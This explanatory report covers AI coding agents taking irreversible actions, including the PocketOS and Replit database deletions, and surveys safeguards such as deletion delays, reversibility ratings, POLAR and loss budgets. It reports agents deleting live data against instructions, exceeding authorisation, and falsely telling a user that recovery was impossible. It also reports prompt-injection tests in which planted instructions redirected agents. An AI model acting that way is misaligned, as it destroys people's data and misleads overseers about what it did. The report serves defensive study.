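OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the company recovered the database and that PocketOS was running again with all its data. Besides the backups that customers set up, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. The agent's request had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the screen where customers manage them.

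Railway had an obvious interest in reporting a full recovery, but Crane, who had just publicly blamed the company and contacted lawyers, confirmed that he had his data back.

PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days, though reports differ on when Crane announced the recovery. Abdelwahab does not give a time for the recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, says Crane announced it on Sunday 26 April. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, says he confirmed it on Monday, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates his post to 27 April. Time zones may explain the difference, since a post written late on Sunday in America would carry Monday's date in Europe.

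Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took his team 30 minutes once he had connected with Crane, who had tagged him on X within ten minutes of the deletion. So most of the two days was probably spent establishing that recovery was possible and reaching somebody who could do it.

Restoring the database recovered the data but did not make up for the Saturday outage and the emergency work. Much of that loss fell on the rental businesses, which had chosen neither the agent nor the host.

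### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying out Replit, a service in which an AI agent writes and runs applications. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function would not work. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported on X that it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was starting to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

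### Possible, available and known

People often call an action "irreversible" without saying whether they mean that nobody can undo it, that the person affected can't undo it, or that whoever took the action believes nobody can. The two deletions differed on these points.

The PocketOS data was recoverable throughout, but only Railway could reach the copies at the other site, and for more than a day it could not tell Crane whether they would help. The agent was probably also mistaken about the volume it was deleting, since nothing in its task called for deleting live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. That reply is weak evidence, because a language model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it describes what led to the action.

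At Replit, Lemkin could undo the deletion himself with a function he already had, though the agent had told him it couldn't be undone. If he had believed the agent and started again from nothing, its mistake could have made the loss permanent.

An agent can therefore do harm by misjudging whether an action is reversible. It may go ahead when it should stop because it wrongly believes that it can undo the action or that the action affects only test data. It may also talk people out of a recovery that would have worked because it wrongly believes that the loss is final. After a deletion, the people affected should ask the company that stores the data, rather than the agent, whether the data can be recovered.

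Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) wrote in *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's customer forum, that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same type of request, and asked whether Railway had a copy. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, whether or not they set up their own, so the employee may have been mistaken, or there may have been no usable copy of that volume. The thread ends without a recovery. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within five days, and that attention may have helped PocketOS get its data back.

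### Why the written rules did not stop the agent

The agent at PocketOS had been instructed not to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them, a rule it quoted in its reply to Crane. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent made the deletion through a request to Railway, so the rule, read literally, did not apply. A broader rule against all irreversible actions would have worked only if the agent recognised that the deletion was irreversible. If it mistook the live volume for a test volume, it could have broken such a rule while appearing to follow it.

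Agents also exceed clear instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs where written instructions were the only restraint. The researchers built the tasks from known failures, so this is not the rate in ordinary use.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had reported. In 4.2% of them, an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and in another 1.2%, an agent asked when it should have continued with the task. People are probably more likely to report a lost database than an unnecessary question, so these figures are weak evidence of how often either happens.

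Crane concluded that instructions to an agent are only advice, and that the systems receiving its requests have to enforce the limits. A token with less power would have been one way to do this, but Crane complained that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, but conceded that the token creation screen did not make this obvious.

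Those options might not have saved PocketOS. Crane wanted the token for managing web addresses, presumably those of the live service, so it had to reach the live environment. He needed a token that could change addresses there but not delete anything. The account, workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes differ in how much of an account they reach, not in what they allow someone to do there.

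### Railway's 48-hour window

Railway already had a better safeguard, but it did not apply to the agent's request. If a person deleted a volume from the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data. But it deleted the data immediately when a program sent the same instruction through its programming interface, or API.

In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab explains how the window works. The system first checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account requires it, asks for a second proof of identity. It then marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If anyone cancels, it restores the volume. If the scheduling process fails, the system removes the deletion mark, so the data stays in place.

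After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave API deletion requests the same 48-hour window and also delayed the deletion of backups. If the agent sent its request today, Crane could cancel the deletion himself without having to find the chief executive. This safeguard works regardless of the agent's information or assumptions.

Delaying a deletion also has one advantage over relying on a backup, which is that cancelling the deletion leaves the data exactly as it was. A backup restores only the data that existed when the copy was made. For PocketOS, the latest known copy was three months old until Railway found a newer one.

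### Comparing the window with an approval gate

Crane instead wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not give, for example by making a person type the volume's name or answer a text message.

In the following comparison, which uses invented numbers, 1% of an agent's deletions are mistakes, permanently losing the data costs $100,000, and an outage followed by a cancelled deletion costs $1,000. The table leaves out the reviewer's time.

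| Safeguard | Average loss per deletion |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| Approval by someone who catches 13.6% of mistakes | $864 |
| Approval by someone who catches half | $500 |
| 48-hour window, with half of mistakes noticed in time | $505 |
| 48-hour window, with 95% noticed in time | $60 |
| Approval that catches half, and a window with 95% noticed | $30 |

In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A recovery window works better than asking for approval if the data is easy to restore and people notice missing data more often than they spot a bad request.

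People can probably recognise a mistaken deletion more easily after it happens than when they review the request. A reviewer has to work out from the request what will happen, and the request may be misleading. The agent at PocketOS could have asked to delete "the staging volume", and a busy person might have agreed. Once the live data is gone, the software stops working and customers call.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. *Postgres DB Recovery* (shawn-gay, 2026) reported a mistaken deletion a few minutes after it happened, and Railway's automatic reply pointed to an emailed link that would restore the volume within 48 hours. These cases make noticing a deletion look easier than it is, because people who don't notice in time don't write to a forum about it that day.

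The window also helps with mistakes that people make themselves. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April meant to delete a volume, so they might well have said yes if asked to confirm. Typing a name like "postgres-volume-vnwG" would not have helped them work out which of the two volumes held the live data, but they would have noticed the missing data within minutes of the deletion.

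Requiring approval would also interrupt automated work. Abdelwahab explains that scripts for testing and releasing software rely on Railway's API to carry out a request as soon as it has checked the token. If every deletion needed a text message, a script that deleted a volume would have to wait for someone to answer. Delaying the deletion instead lets the script carry on, and nobody has to pay attention unless something has gone wrong. It also avoids the risk that reviewers become less attentive when they are asked for approval too often.

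There is still a good case for Crane's proposal where a deletion would take a business offline. The window saves the data, but it may not prevent an outage before someone notices the deletion and cancels it. A text message asking Crane to approve the deletion of his live database, while the agent was supposed to be working on a test copy, would probably have surprised him enough to refuse. Such messages would be rare, so he would have little chance to get used to approving them. In the table, adding approval to a window that already works well saves another $30 per deletion, which is more than a minute of his time is likely to cost. Approval would not be worthwhile for the test volumes that agents create and delete all day, because their data is worth far less.

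### What the window leaves out

A 48-hour recovery window can be too short. The agent deleted PocketOS's volume on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane's customers rent out cars at weekends and noticed at once, but an accounting firm might not have found out until Monday morning. An archive opened once a year could disappear without anyone noticing for months, unless an administrator read the email. A longer window would help, but the host would have to store the data for longer, and customers with good reason to want personal records destroyed would have to wait longer.

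The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay. Railway's published code allows a signal to cancel a scheduled deletion or override the delay. If a token that can delete a volume could also send an override, an agent trying to free up space could schedule the deletion and then skip the delay.

Railway can delay the deletion of a volume, but not a command run inside a database. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad described losing a business's bookings, customer records and financial data to such a command, which left the volume intact. Another user replied that Railway could not reverse individual commands and that only backups would have helped. The customer had read Abdelwahab's post about PocketOS and asked for the same recovery, and later complained that the post arguably made Railway's protection seem broader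 than it was. People who overestimate what an undo function covers may not make their own backups. Those backups need to be stored where the agent's token can't access them.

The larger gap is that most agent actions are not deletions. A host can delay a deletion for two days because it still has the data and hardly anyone is waiting for it to be destroyed. Somebody is usually waiting for a payment or a message, and once it has been sent, getting it back depends on the recipient, as Citibank found.

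Even a cooperative recipient may not be able to undo a disclosure of data. If the agent had published PocketOS's customer records instead of deleting them, Railway's offsite copies would not have helped, because too many people would have had the data. PocketOS could have taken the page down within minutes, but it could not have known who had already copied the records.

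## Rating in advance whether an agent's action can be undone

Railway could delay the deletion of a volume because its engineers knew which requests destroyed data and how to cancel them. A company whose agent can edit files, book rooms and post announcements would have to work this out for every tool. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published Reversibility Classes, a scheme that rates each tool before any agent uses it. A gate, a program between the agent and its tools, then uses the rating to determine whether the agent must ask a person first.

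### The five classes

The examples in this table apply the scheme's definitions to some everyday tasks.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Search for hotels |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
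| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Book a refundable room |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Change who can log in to an account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | Publish a post |

R1 depends on the three conditions for exact restoration described earlier: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state itself, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log might contain every detail of the earlier state without giving the agent a way to restore it.

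If the gate doesn't recognise a tool, it applies R4. A company can write rules that lower the rating for particular uses, but each rule has to describe a narrow use known to be harmless. For example, a database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. A rule that lowered the rating for every such command would let some changes through. This default creates extra approval requests whenever the company adds a tool, but it doesn't rely on the agent's guess, which was probably wrong at PocketOS.

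The ratings assume that a tool does what the agent asked, so they would not cover a fault like the one in Knight's router. They also leave out severity. A routine email to a customer is R4, while a $1 million purchase with a known 10% cancellation fee could be R2. The email therefore gets the stricter policy, although cancelling the purchase would cost the company $100,000 and a typical email puts almost nothing at risk. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes a similar rule for robots, which would need fresh consent for any irreversible act, including throwing away someone's belongings.

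### A file edit, a hotel booking and a public post

An edit to a private file is R1 if the gate confirms that someone saved a copy before the agent made the change. If the copy can't be saved, the edit gets the rating it would have without one. In the paper's file experiments that was R4, and the gate withheld the edit. The copy covers only that file. If saving the file automatically sends an invoice, restoring the old text does not recall the invoice.

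The refundable hotel booking is R2 if the agent can cancel it, because the cost of cancelling is known to be $1,000. If the agent can book but not cancel, the booking is R3, because the agent needs the finance officer's help to undo it. The hotel gives refunds only for cancellations made at least a week before the meeting, so a booking made five days before is non-refundable. That booking would be R4, or perhaps R3 if the company might find another group to take the rooms. The tool and price can be the same in all these cases, so the gate has to check the dates and the agent's permissions as well as the tool's name.

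A public post is R4 even if the agent can delete it a minute later, because deleting the post does not make its readers forget it. Any other intended delivery of content to outsiders is also R4, even if the company keeps a backup. Incidental notifications are harder to classify. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically emails the guests, the scheme rates only the calendar change. A reviewer who counted the email would choose a stricter class.

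### Disagreement about the ratings

Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with help from AI. They placed 333 (62%) in R0, 115 (21%) in R4, and the other 88 in the three classes between.

Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, including all those the draft rated R1 or R2. He left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were less strict. He gave the first nine interactively and approved the other 139 in batches after an AI suggested them. One suggestion rated a browser search tool as having no effect because the AI missed an option to write the results to a file.

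This review can't establish how accurate the draft is, because Sufi is a co-author and had an AI's suggestions in front of him. Two independent reviewers might agree more or less often. The 51% match rate also understates agreement across the whole registry, because the review deliberately oversampled the middle classes. Sufi agreed with the draft on 28 of the 34 R0 tools he checked and 30 of the 34 R4 tools. If the sampled tools are typical of their classes, his ratings would match the draft for about 74% of the registry.

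The disagreement over R1 is more serious. Of the 31 tools that the draft rated R1, Sufi kept one and moved the other 30 to stricter classes. R1 is the only class that allows an agent to change something without asking, and under his ratings hardly any tools would be in it. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. These vary between companies, so a company can't safely copy the ratings without checking them against its own systems.

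Many tools already carry simpler labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into classes for 481 tools and got the same rating as their draft for 363 of them. The labels would have skipped approval for 20 tools where the draft required it, and required approval for 41 where the draft did not. The labels cannot mark an action as compensable, so they don't distinguish a refundable booking from a final one. They also come from the tool's maker, whom the company may have no reason to trust.

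### Nearly the same number of approval requests

Letting agents skip approval for changes rated easy to undo did not reduce approval requests in a test by Waghmare and Sufi. They used recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing simulated office and customer-service tasks, and counted how often a gate based on the ratings would have required approval. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have produced 1,904 approval requests, slightly more than the 1,895 produced by simply requiring approval before any action that changes data.

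The classes made so little difference partly because of the tasks. Airline, retail and telecom work accounted for 1,819 of the requests, and the two rules triggered them equally often on those tasks. The gate triggers a request for everything rated R2 or higher, so it could have reduced the number of requests only if some of the changes had been R1. In the whole test, saving copies of files before the agent added to them removed only one request from the harmless runs.

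A pre-approved budget for compensable actions might save more, because an agent could then book and cancel refundable rooms without asking. The test gave the agents no such budget, so it did not show whether this would work.

The recordings also included 949 runs in which an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and 29 of those successes could be linked to a particular action. The gate would have triggered an approval request before the action in all 29, compared with 18 under the plain rule.

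All 11 extra cases depended on a separate rule about leaks. Once an agent has read data, the gate treats a visit to an unapproved web page as R4, because the agent could send the data out by visiting the page. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 attacks and made 1,891 requests, almost the same as the plain rule. In this test, watching for leaks mattered much more than having five classes.

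Asking for approval stops an attack only if the person refuses. If reviewers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about four of the 29 attacks.

### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

Suppose an agent puts a wrong figure in a shared report, and a colleague then rewrites a different paragraph. If the agent restores the copy it saved before its edit, it removes the wrong figure but also loses the colleague's rewrite.

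Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an edit, using four versions of a small text file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
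| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

All four versions gave the same results. Restoring the whole file always brought back the original, so a test that only compared the file with its earlier state would have passed despite the lost work.

The same thing happened with databases. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the agent undid its action by deleting the table. The database looked as it had at the start, but the new row was lost. An experiment with Git, the version-tracking program, had a worse result. A contributor saved work after the agent did, and the usual command for undoing the latest change then removed the contributor's change from the history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file survived on disk.

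These tests were small and scripted, and nobody edited anything while the undo was running, so they can't measure how often agents destroy later work. They do show that undoing an action is itself an action that can cause permanent loss. If a colleague may have made changes since the original edit, the agent needs to check again before restoring anything, even if that edit was rated R1.

How much an undo recovers can also depend on software the agent's owner hardly thinks about. In another experiment, the researchers typed text into a web form, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. Text in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor came back in none of them. The correct rating for closing a tab therefore depends on the browser and the kind of text field.

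*Revisable by Design* separates the information an agent holds from what it has changed in the outside world. A developer can always erase the agent's recent context, which is easier than undoing its actions, but any hotel booking it made will remain, and without a record of it, the agent might book again.

The policy for R1 is to act and then notify, so that somebody can object. The longer the objection takes, the more work colleagues may build on the mistake. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives a reason not to leave the notification to the agent. It tests whether agents go ahead when a tool may not have shown them every relevant record. In one set of tests, four of 13 agents acted more often when the action was reversible instead of irreversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another set, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which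 they acted. The gate could send the notice instead, as Railway does when it emails administrators about a scheduled deletion.

### Searching for a way back

*POLAR*, a system published in October 2026, looks for a series of steps that would undo an agent's next action. Planning researchers had posed this problem long before language models could use tools. In *On Reversing Actions*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber asked which sequence of actions would return an agent to its previous state. They noted that this differs from ordinary planning because the previous state is generally unknown.

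A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. POLAR combines this with the current records, such as the state of a reservation, and works backwards from the agent's latest proposed step. It gives each step a score φ between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry.
- A step that can reverse itself under certain conditions scores w if they hold, and 0 otherwise.
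- A step with partial compensation scores w × (1 − l), where l is the weight given to the loss.
- A step that uses something up for good, or sends something outside the system, scores 0.

The score for the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step).

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's agent to add a bag, change a flight and email a travel certificate. This sequence is invented, but the scores below are ones POLAR gives to these kinds of steps.

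| Step | Way back | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a bag | Change the same reservation again | 0.99 |
| Change the flight | Change it back and pay the difference | 0.855 |
| Email the certificate | None | 0 |

The first two steps together score 0.855, above the threshold of 0.80, so POLAR would allow them. Adding the email lowers the score to 0, so POLAR would refuse the sequence and identify the email as the reason. A developer who disagrees can find and correct the entry responsible, which would be harder if a language model had simply judged the request unsafe.

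Taking the minimum prevents a harmless step from hiding an irreversible one, but it ignores how losses add up. Suppose the author is certain that a refundable hotel booking loses 10% on cancellation. With w = 1 and l = 0.1, each booking scores 0.9. Canceling ten $10,000 bookings would cost $10,000, but the sequence would still score 0.9. POLAR calculates a cumulative loss but uses it only to choose between recovery routes that have already passed the threshold.

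The score also leaves out the amount at stake, so a $100 room and a $1 million conference get the same result if undoing either one loses 10%. It combines doubt and loss in a single number, so an author who is 90% confident that an action can be undone for free gives it 0.9, the same as an action that can certainly be undone at a 10% loss. The two cases need different responses because testing the undo might remove the doubt but would not remove the loss.

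### What POLAR's tests measured

The researchers tried POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They measured task reward, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects whether an agent completed its task correctly. The table shows how reward changed when POLAR could refuse the agent's actions.

| Business | Models that improved, out of six | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
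|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 | +0.053 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| Retail | 1 | −0.097 | 0.029 | 0.242 |
| Telecom | 3 | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

With POLAR, reward rose in only eight of the 18 settings (each of six models in three businesses). In comparisons of the same task with and without POLAR, the 95% interval for the difference in reward was entirely above zero in four settings and entirely below zero in four others.

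The four models that did worst on airline tasks without POLAR each gained at least 0.109 in reward with it, while the two best lost reward. The weaker models may often have made wrong changes, which a refusal would prevent. On retail tasks, POLAR frequently blocked returns and exchanges because they had effects outside the system. Customers can have good reasons for these requests, so refusing them probably explains some of the lost reward.

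It is also unclear whether searching for a way to undo a change helped. In a separate comparison, the researchers ran a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline's tools had none, so this version refused almost every change. It still raised the reward of Qwen3-8B, one of the weaker models, by 0.087, about as much as the full system's 0.080.

None of these figures measures prevented harm. POLAR blocked 1,745 actions in its main tests, but nobody labelled which of them would have hurt a customer or gone beyond what the customer had authorised. Changes in reward don't show this either, because an agent can lose reward when POLAR prevents a disaster and gain it when no disaster was close. A better test would have people label the blocked actions independently and compare POLAR with a simple program that refuses every change.

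### Measures that agents learn from experience

Somebody has to write POLAR's entries by hand for each new set of tools. Earlier researchers tried instead to have programs learn whether an action can be undone, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

In 2017, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to reset themselves as well as to do a task. The agents learned to estimate whether they could get back from a situation, and avoided those they could not reliably get back from. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for reducing the range of states it can still reach, even if the task does not need those states. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a program to predict which of two states tends to come first. If an intact vase regularly comes before a broken one and never after it, breaking the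 vase is probably irreversible.

POLAR's graded score continues this work, but its hand-written entries have one practical advantage. Before its agent sends anything, a company can write down that an email to a customer can't be taken back, so the agent doesn't have to learn this by trial and error.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Ratings of tools do not measure how often agents use the irreversible ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from customers using its models through its programming interface. A tool call is a single request by an agent, such as to read a file or send a message. Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

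Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. Because irreversible calls are so rare, small classification errors can change their estimated share substantially. If Claude caught 80% of the irreversible calls but also wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, the true share would be about 0.4%. If it missed half of the irreversible calls and wrongly flagged none of the others, the true share would be 1.6%.

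Claude also judged each call without seeing the agent's whole session. At PocketOS, whether the deletion was permanent depended on Railway's offsite backups, which would not have appeared in the agent's request. The sample mixed real work with tests, covered only one company's models, and gave more weight to agents that make many calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit a file dozens of times.

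Irreversible actions could therefore still be common in some kinds of work, despite the low overall figure. The figure also understates how often a whole task includes one. If a task took 50 calls and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of such tasks would include at least one. The real proportion is probably lower, since irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain jobs, such as writing to customers.

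Agents may also be gaining more ways to change things. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% to 65%. The rest went to tools that read data or help an agent reason.

Most of the action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, and many edits can be undone, so this increase doesn't measure irreversible actions. Downloads also count how often people install a tool, not how often agents use it, and Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the tool packages. Still, tools for financial transactions were spreading quickly, so Anthropic's figure from early 2026 may soon be out of date.

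If 0.8% of an agent's calls were irreversible and a company asked a person to approve only those, the person would review one call in 125. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings, the person would have reviewed about one call in five. Either rate is much less work than approving every call, but the person would still review routine emails and would never review a refundable purchase, however large.

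## Fifty purchasing agents: affordable losses that add up

A company that rates each action separately may lose more than it can afford, because acceptable losses can add up. Mohammadi simulates a company with fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line and allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a trading day, where exposure is what it would lose if it had to get out of its orders.

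On an ordinary day, the agents buy at different times and stay within that total. Then an alert about a supplier's prices gives all fifty a good reason to buy at once. Each order is within its agent's limit, but together they expose the company to far more than $250,000. *Toward a Science of Intent* makes the general point that an institution can allow each step individually but prohibit the whole sequence, for example because of cumulative risk.

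The remedy is a loss budget, which limits the running total of losses instead of the loss from each action. Knight Capital needed the same kind of limit on its router. Mohammadi's version, the irreversibility budget, also accounts for how much the company could recover from each order.

### Charging each order to a shared balance

Each order adds a charge to the company's balance, based on a cautious estimate of the order's residual loss, S(1 − r). In the simulation, the company can recover 75% of an order's price on average, but the share varies by order. Mohammadi sets the charge at the 95th percentile of the residual loss, so only one order in twenty would lose more than its charge. The charge comes to 52% of the price, or $7,800 for a typical $15,000 order.

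A program that sits between the agents and the suppliers handles each order as follows:

1. It works out the charge from its own records of what kind of order this is, whatever the agent claims.
2. It checks the balances of the agent, the group of agents working on the same process, and the company.
3. If the charge would take any of these over its budget, the program refuses the order or sends it to a person.
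4. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all the balances at once, and the agent can place the order.
5. It confirms the charge when the order goes through, or releases it if the agent cancels.

Reserving the charge first stops two agents from both spending the last $8,000. If a person approves an order that the budget would not allow, the program records it in a separate account, so the approval does not raise the ordinary budget.

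If every order costs $15,000, the budget allows 32 orders, with total charges of $249,600. The average residual loss is $3,750 per order, so all 32 would lose about $120,000, or 48% of the tolerance. The simulation gave the same average.

About half the tolerance goes unused because the program budgets for every order to go badly, and 32 orders rarely all go badly at once. If the recoveries were independent, the company could place about 59 such orders and still have a 95% chance of staying within $250,000. But if one event made all the recoveries worse, even 32 orders might be too many.

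### What happened when every agent bought at once

Mohammadi divides the simulated period into 1,000 steps. An agent normally has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order in each step, rising to 5% for the 50 steps after the alert. The fifty agents would therefore propose about 24 ordinary orders and 125 prompted by the alert. At $15,000 each, the orders would cost $2.2 million and create about $560,000 of exposure.

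With only separate limits, exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance and exceeded it in all 300 runs. The shared budget kept exposure within the tolerance in every run, as long as the charges were right.

The gap widened as the company added agents. Separate limits were safe with ten agents, but exposure reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 and 48 times with 1,000. The budget kept exposure near 0.48 times the tolerance throughout. The 48-fold figure assumes that the company still tolerates a loss of only $250,000 with twenty times as many agents, but a company that large could probably afford to lose more. Even so, somebody would have to adjust separate limits whenever the number of agents changed.

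Dividing the budget equally would avoid that problem but leave each agent only $5,000 of charges, too little for one typical order. Another option is to stop all orders once the company sees that its exposure has reached $250,000. In the simulation, this worked almost perfectly when the company saw its exposure immediately, but exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance when the company saw it 50 steps late.

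The budget also limits how much an attacker can move by splitting a large transfer into small ones. Separate limits let an entire $1.5 million transfer through in pieces. The budget allowed $459,000, however small the pieces, and limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced that to $200,000.

### The orders it refused

The budget allowed only 14% of the burst, or about 18 of the 125 orders. The basic rule takes orders as they arrive, so these were not necessarily the most useful 18. Once the burst used up the budget, the agents couldn't buy even routine supplies until it refilled.

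If the alert was right and prices rose by 10%, the 107 refused orders would cost about $160,000 more later. The company would pay the increase on everything it still needed, whereas exposure becomes a loss only if it has to get out of its orders. A budget that keeps the company within its tolerance could therefore still cost it money.

Raising the budget lets more orders through but weakens the protection. With a budget of twice the tolerance, exposure exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs. Mohammadi also tested letting an authority approve up to 50 exceptions. This allowed 93% of the orders that followed the burst and added $75,000 of approved exposure.

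That test does not show that the authority would decide well. Mohammadi counts a run as a failure only if *unapproved* exposure exceeds the tolerance, so someone who approved every exception without reading it could not cause a failure. A manager who received 107 separate requests, each for a sensible $15,000 order, might well approve them all without reading them.

It would be better to ask the manager once whether the company wants to buy nearly $1.9 million of supplies at today's prices. She may know that demand is falling or that the warehouse is full, and she can consider the total before approving any of it. The budget is useful here for deciding when to ask her.

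### Wrong charges and losses that arrive together

The budget limits total charges, so it limits actual losses only if the charges are accurate. When Mohammadi halved the charges, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Charges four times too high were safe, but the agents could place only 5% of their proposed orders by value. People notice refused orders immediately, whereas charges that are too low may go unnoticed until losses occur. Mohammadi therefore recommends setting uncertain charges too high.

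Charges can also be wrong when someone mislabels an action. When a group of colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million, and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance. The program therefore uses its own records to classify actions. If an action could belong to more than one type, the program applies the highest of the matching charges.

A harder problem arises when the event that prompts the orders also makes them more difficult to cancel. In one test, the average recovery during the burst fell from 75% to 25%. Suppose the company has placed 18 orders from the burst and 14 ordinary ones. It would lose $202,500 on the first group and $52,500 on the second, a total of $255,000, even though the charges still add up to less than $250,000. In the simulation, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs.

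The program could raise its charges as soon as it detects a burst, but it would have to act very quickly. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and with a delay of ten, detection made no difference. About 2.5 orders arrive at each step of the burst, and 18 orders use up the available budget, so the budget runs out in roughly seven steps, before a ten-step delay is over.

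A percentile can also miss rare losses. Suppose two purchases each have an independent 4% chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise lose nothing. The 95th percentile of each loss is zero, so neither purchase adds a charge. But the chance that at least one loses money is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of the combined loss is $10,000. Mohammadi acknowledges this weakness and points to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, as a measure that avoids it. Under that measure, each purchase would add a charge of $8,000.

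Mohammadi supports the assumption that agents act alike with 38,452 recordings from two public tests of AI agents. Agents with the same task tended to take the same kind of external action. When researchers planted a malicious instruction in material that agents with different tasks would read, an average of 84% of those agents took the same external action. This is good evidence that a shared prompt can trigger the same action in many agents, but the recordings do not show whether the resulting losses would be correlated. The rest of the study is a simulation with invented recovery rates, so it shows how a loss budget could work or fail, but not how much money the budget would save a real company.

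### A budget for military agents

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an irreversibility budget for military AI agents that scores actions instead of measuring them in dollars. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The score depends on how far someone could undo the action, how much it affects and how urgently they would have to reverse it. The agent adds up its scores and must pause for human re-authorisation when the total reaches the budget the commander set.

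In Sahoo's hypothetical example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5.0 and share a group budget of 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the group budget can stop the drones before any one of them reaches its own limit. The purchasing company needed the same protection.

Using scores avoids the need to put a price on harm, but it makes it hard to tell what the commander has accepted. Ten actions that each score 0.1 use as much of the budget as one completely irreversible action. Read literally, the rule would also let an agent take five completely irreversible actions before pausing at 5.0. An agent at 4.9 could still take another, because it pauses only after reaching the limit. Mohammadi's program avoids this by checking the total before each action.

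Sahoo partly addresses these problems by requiring agents to show their planned actions and the projected total, so that the commander can intervene earlier. The framework also restricts agents for reasons other than the budget, such as a gap between their beliefs and the commander's. That gap is the trigger in the example, where an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data and the framework limits them to reversible actions while 71% of the budget remains. The example therefore never shows the budget stopping an action.

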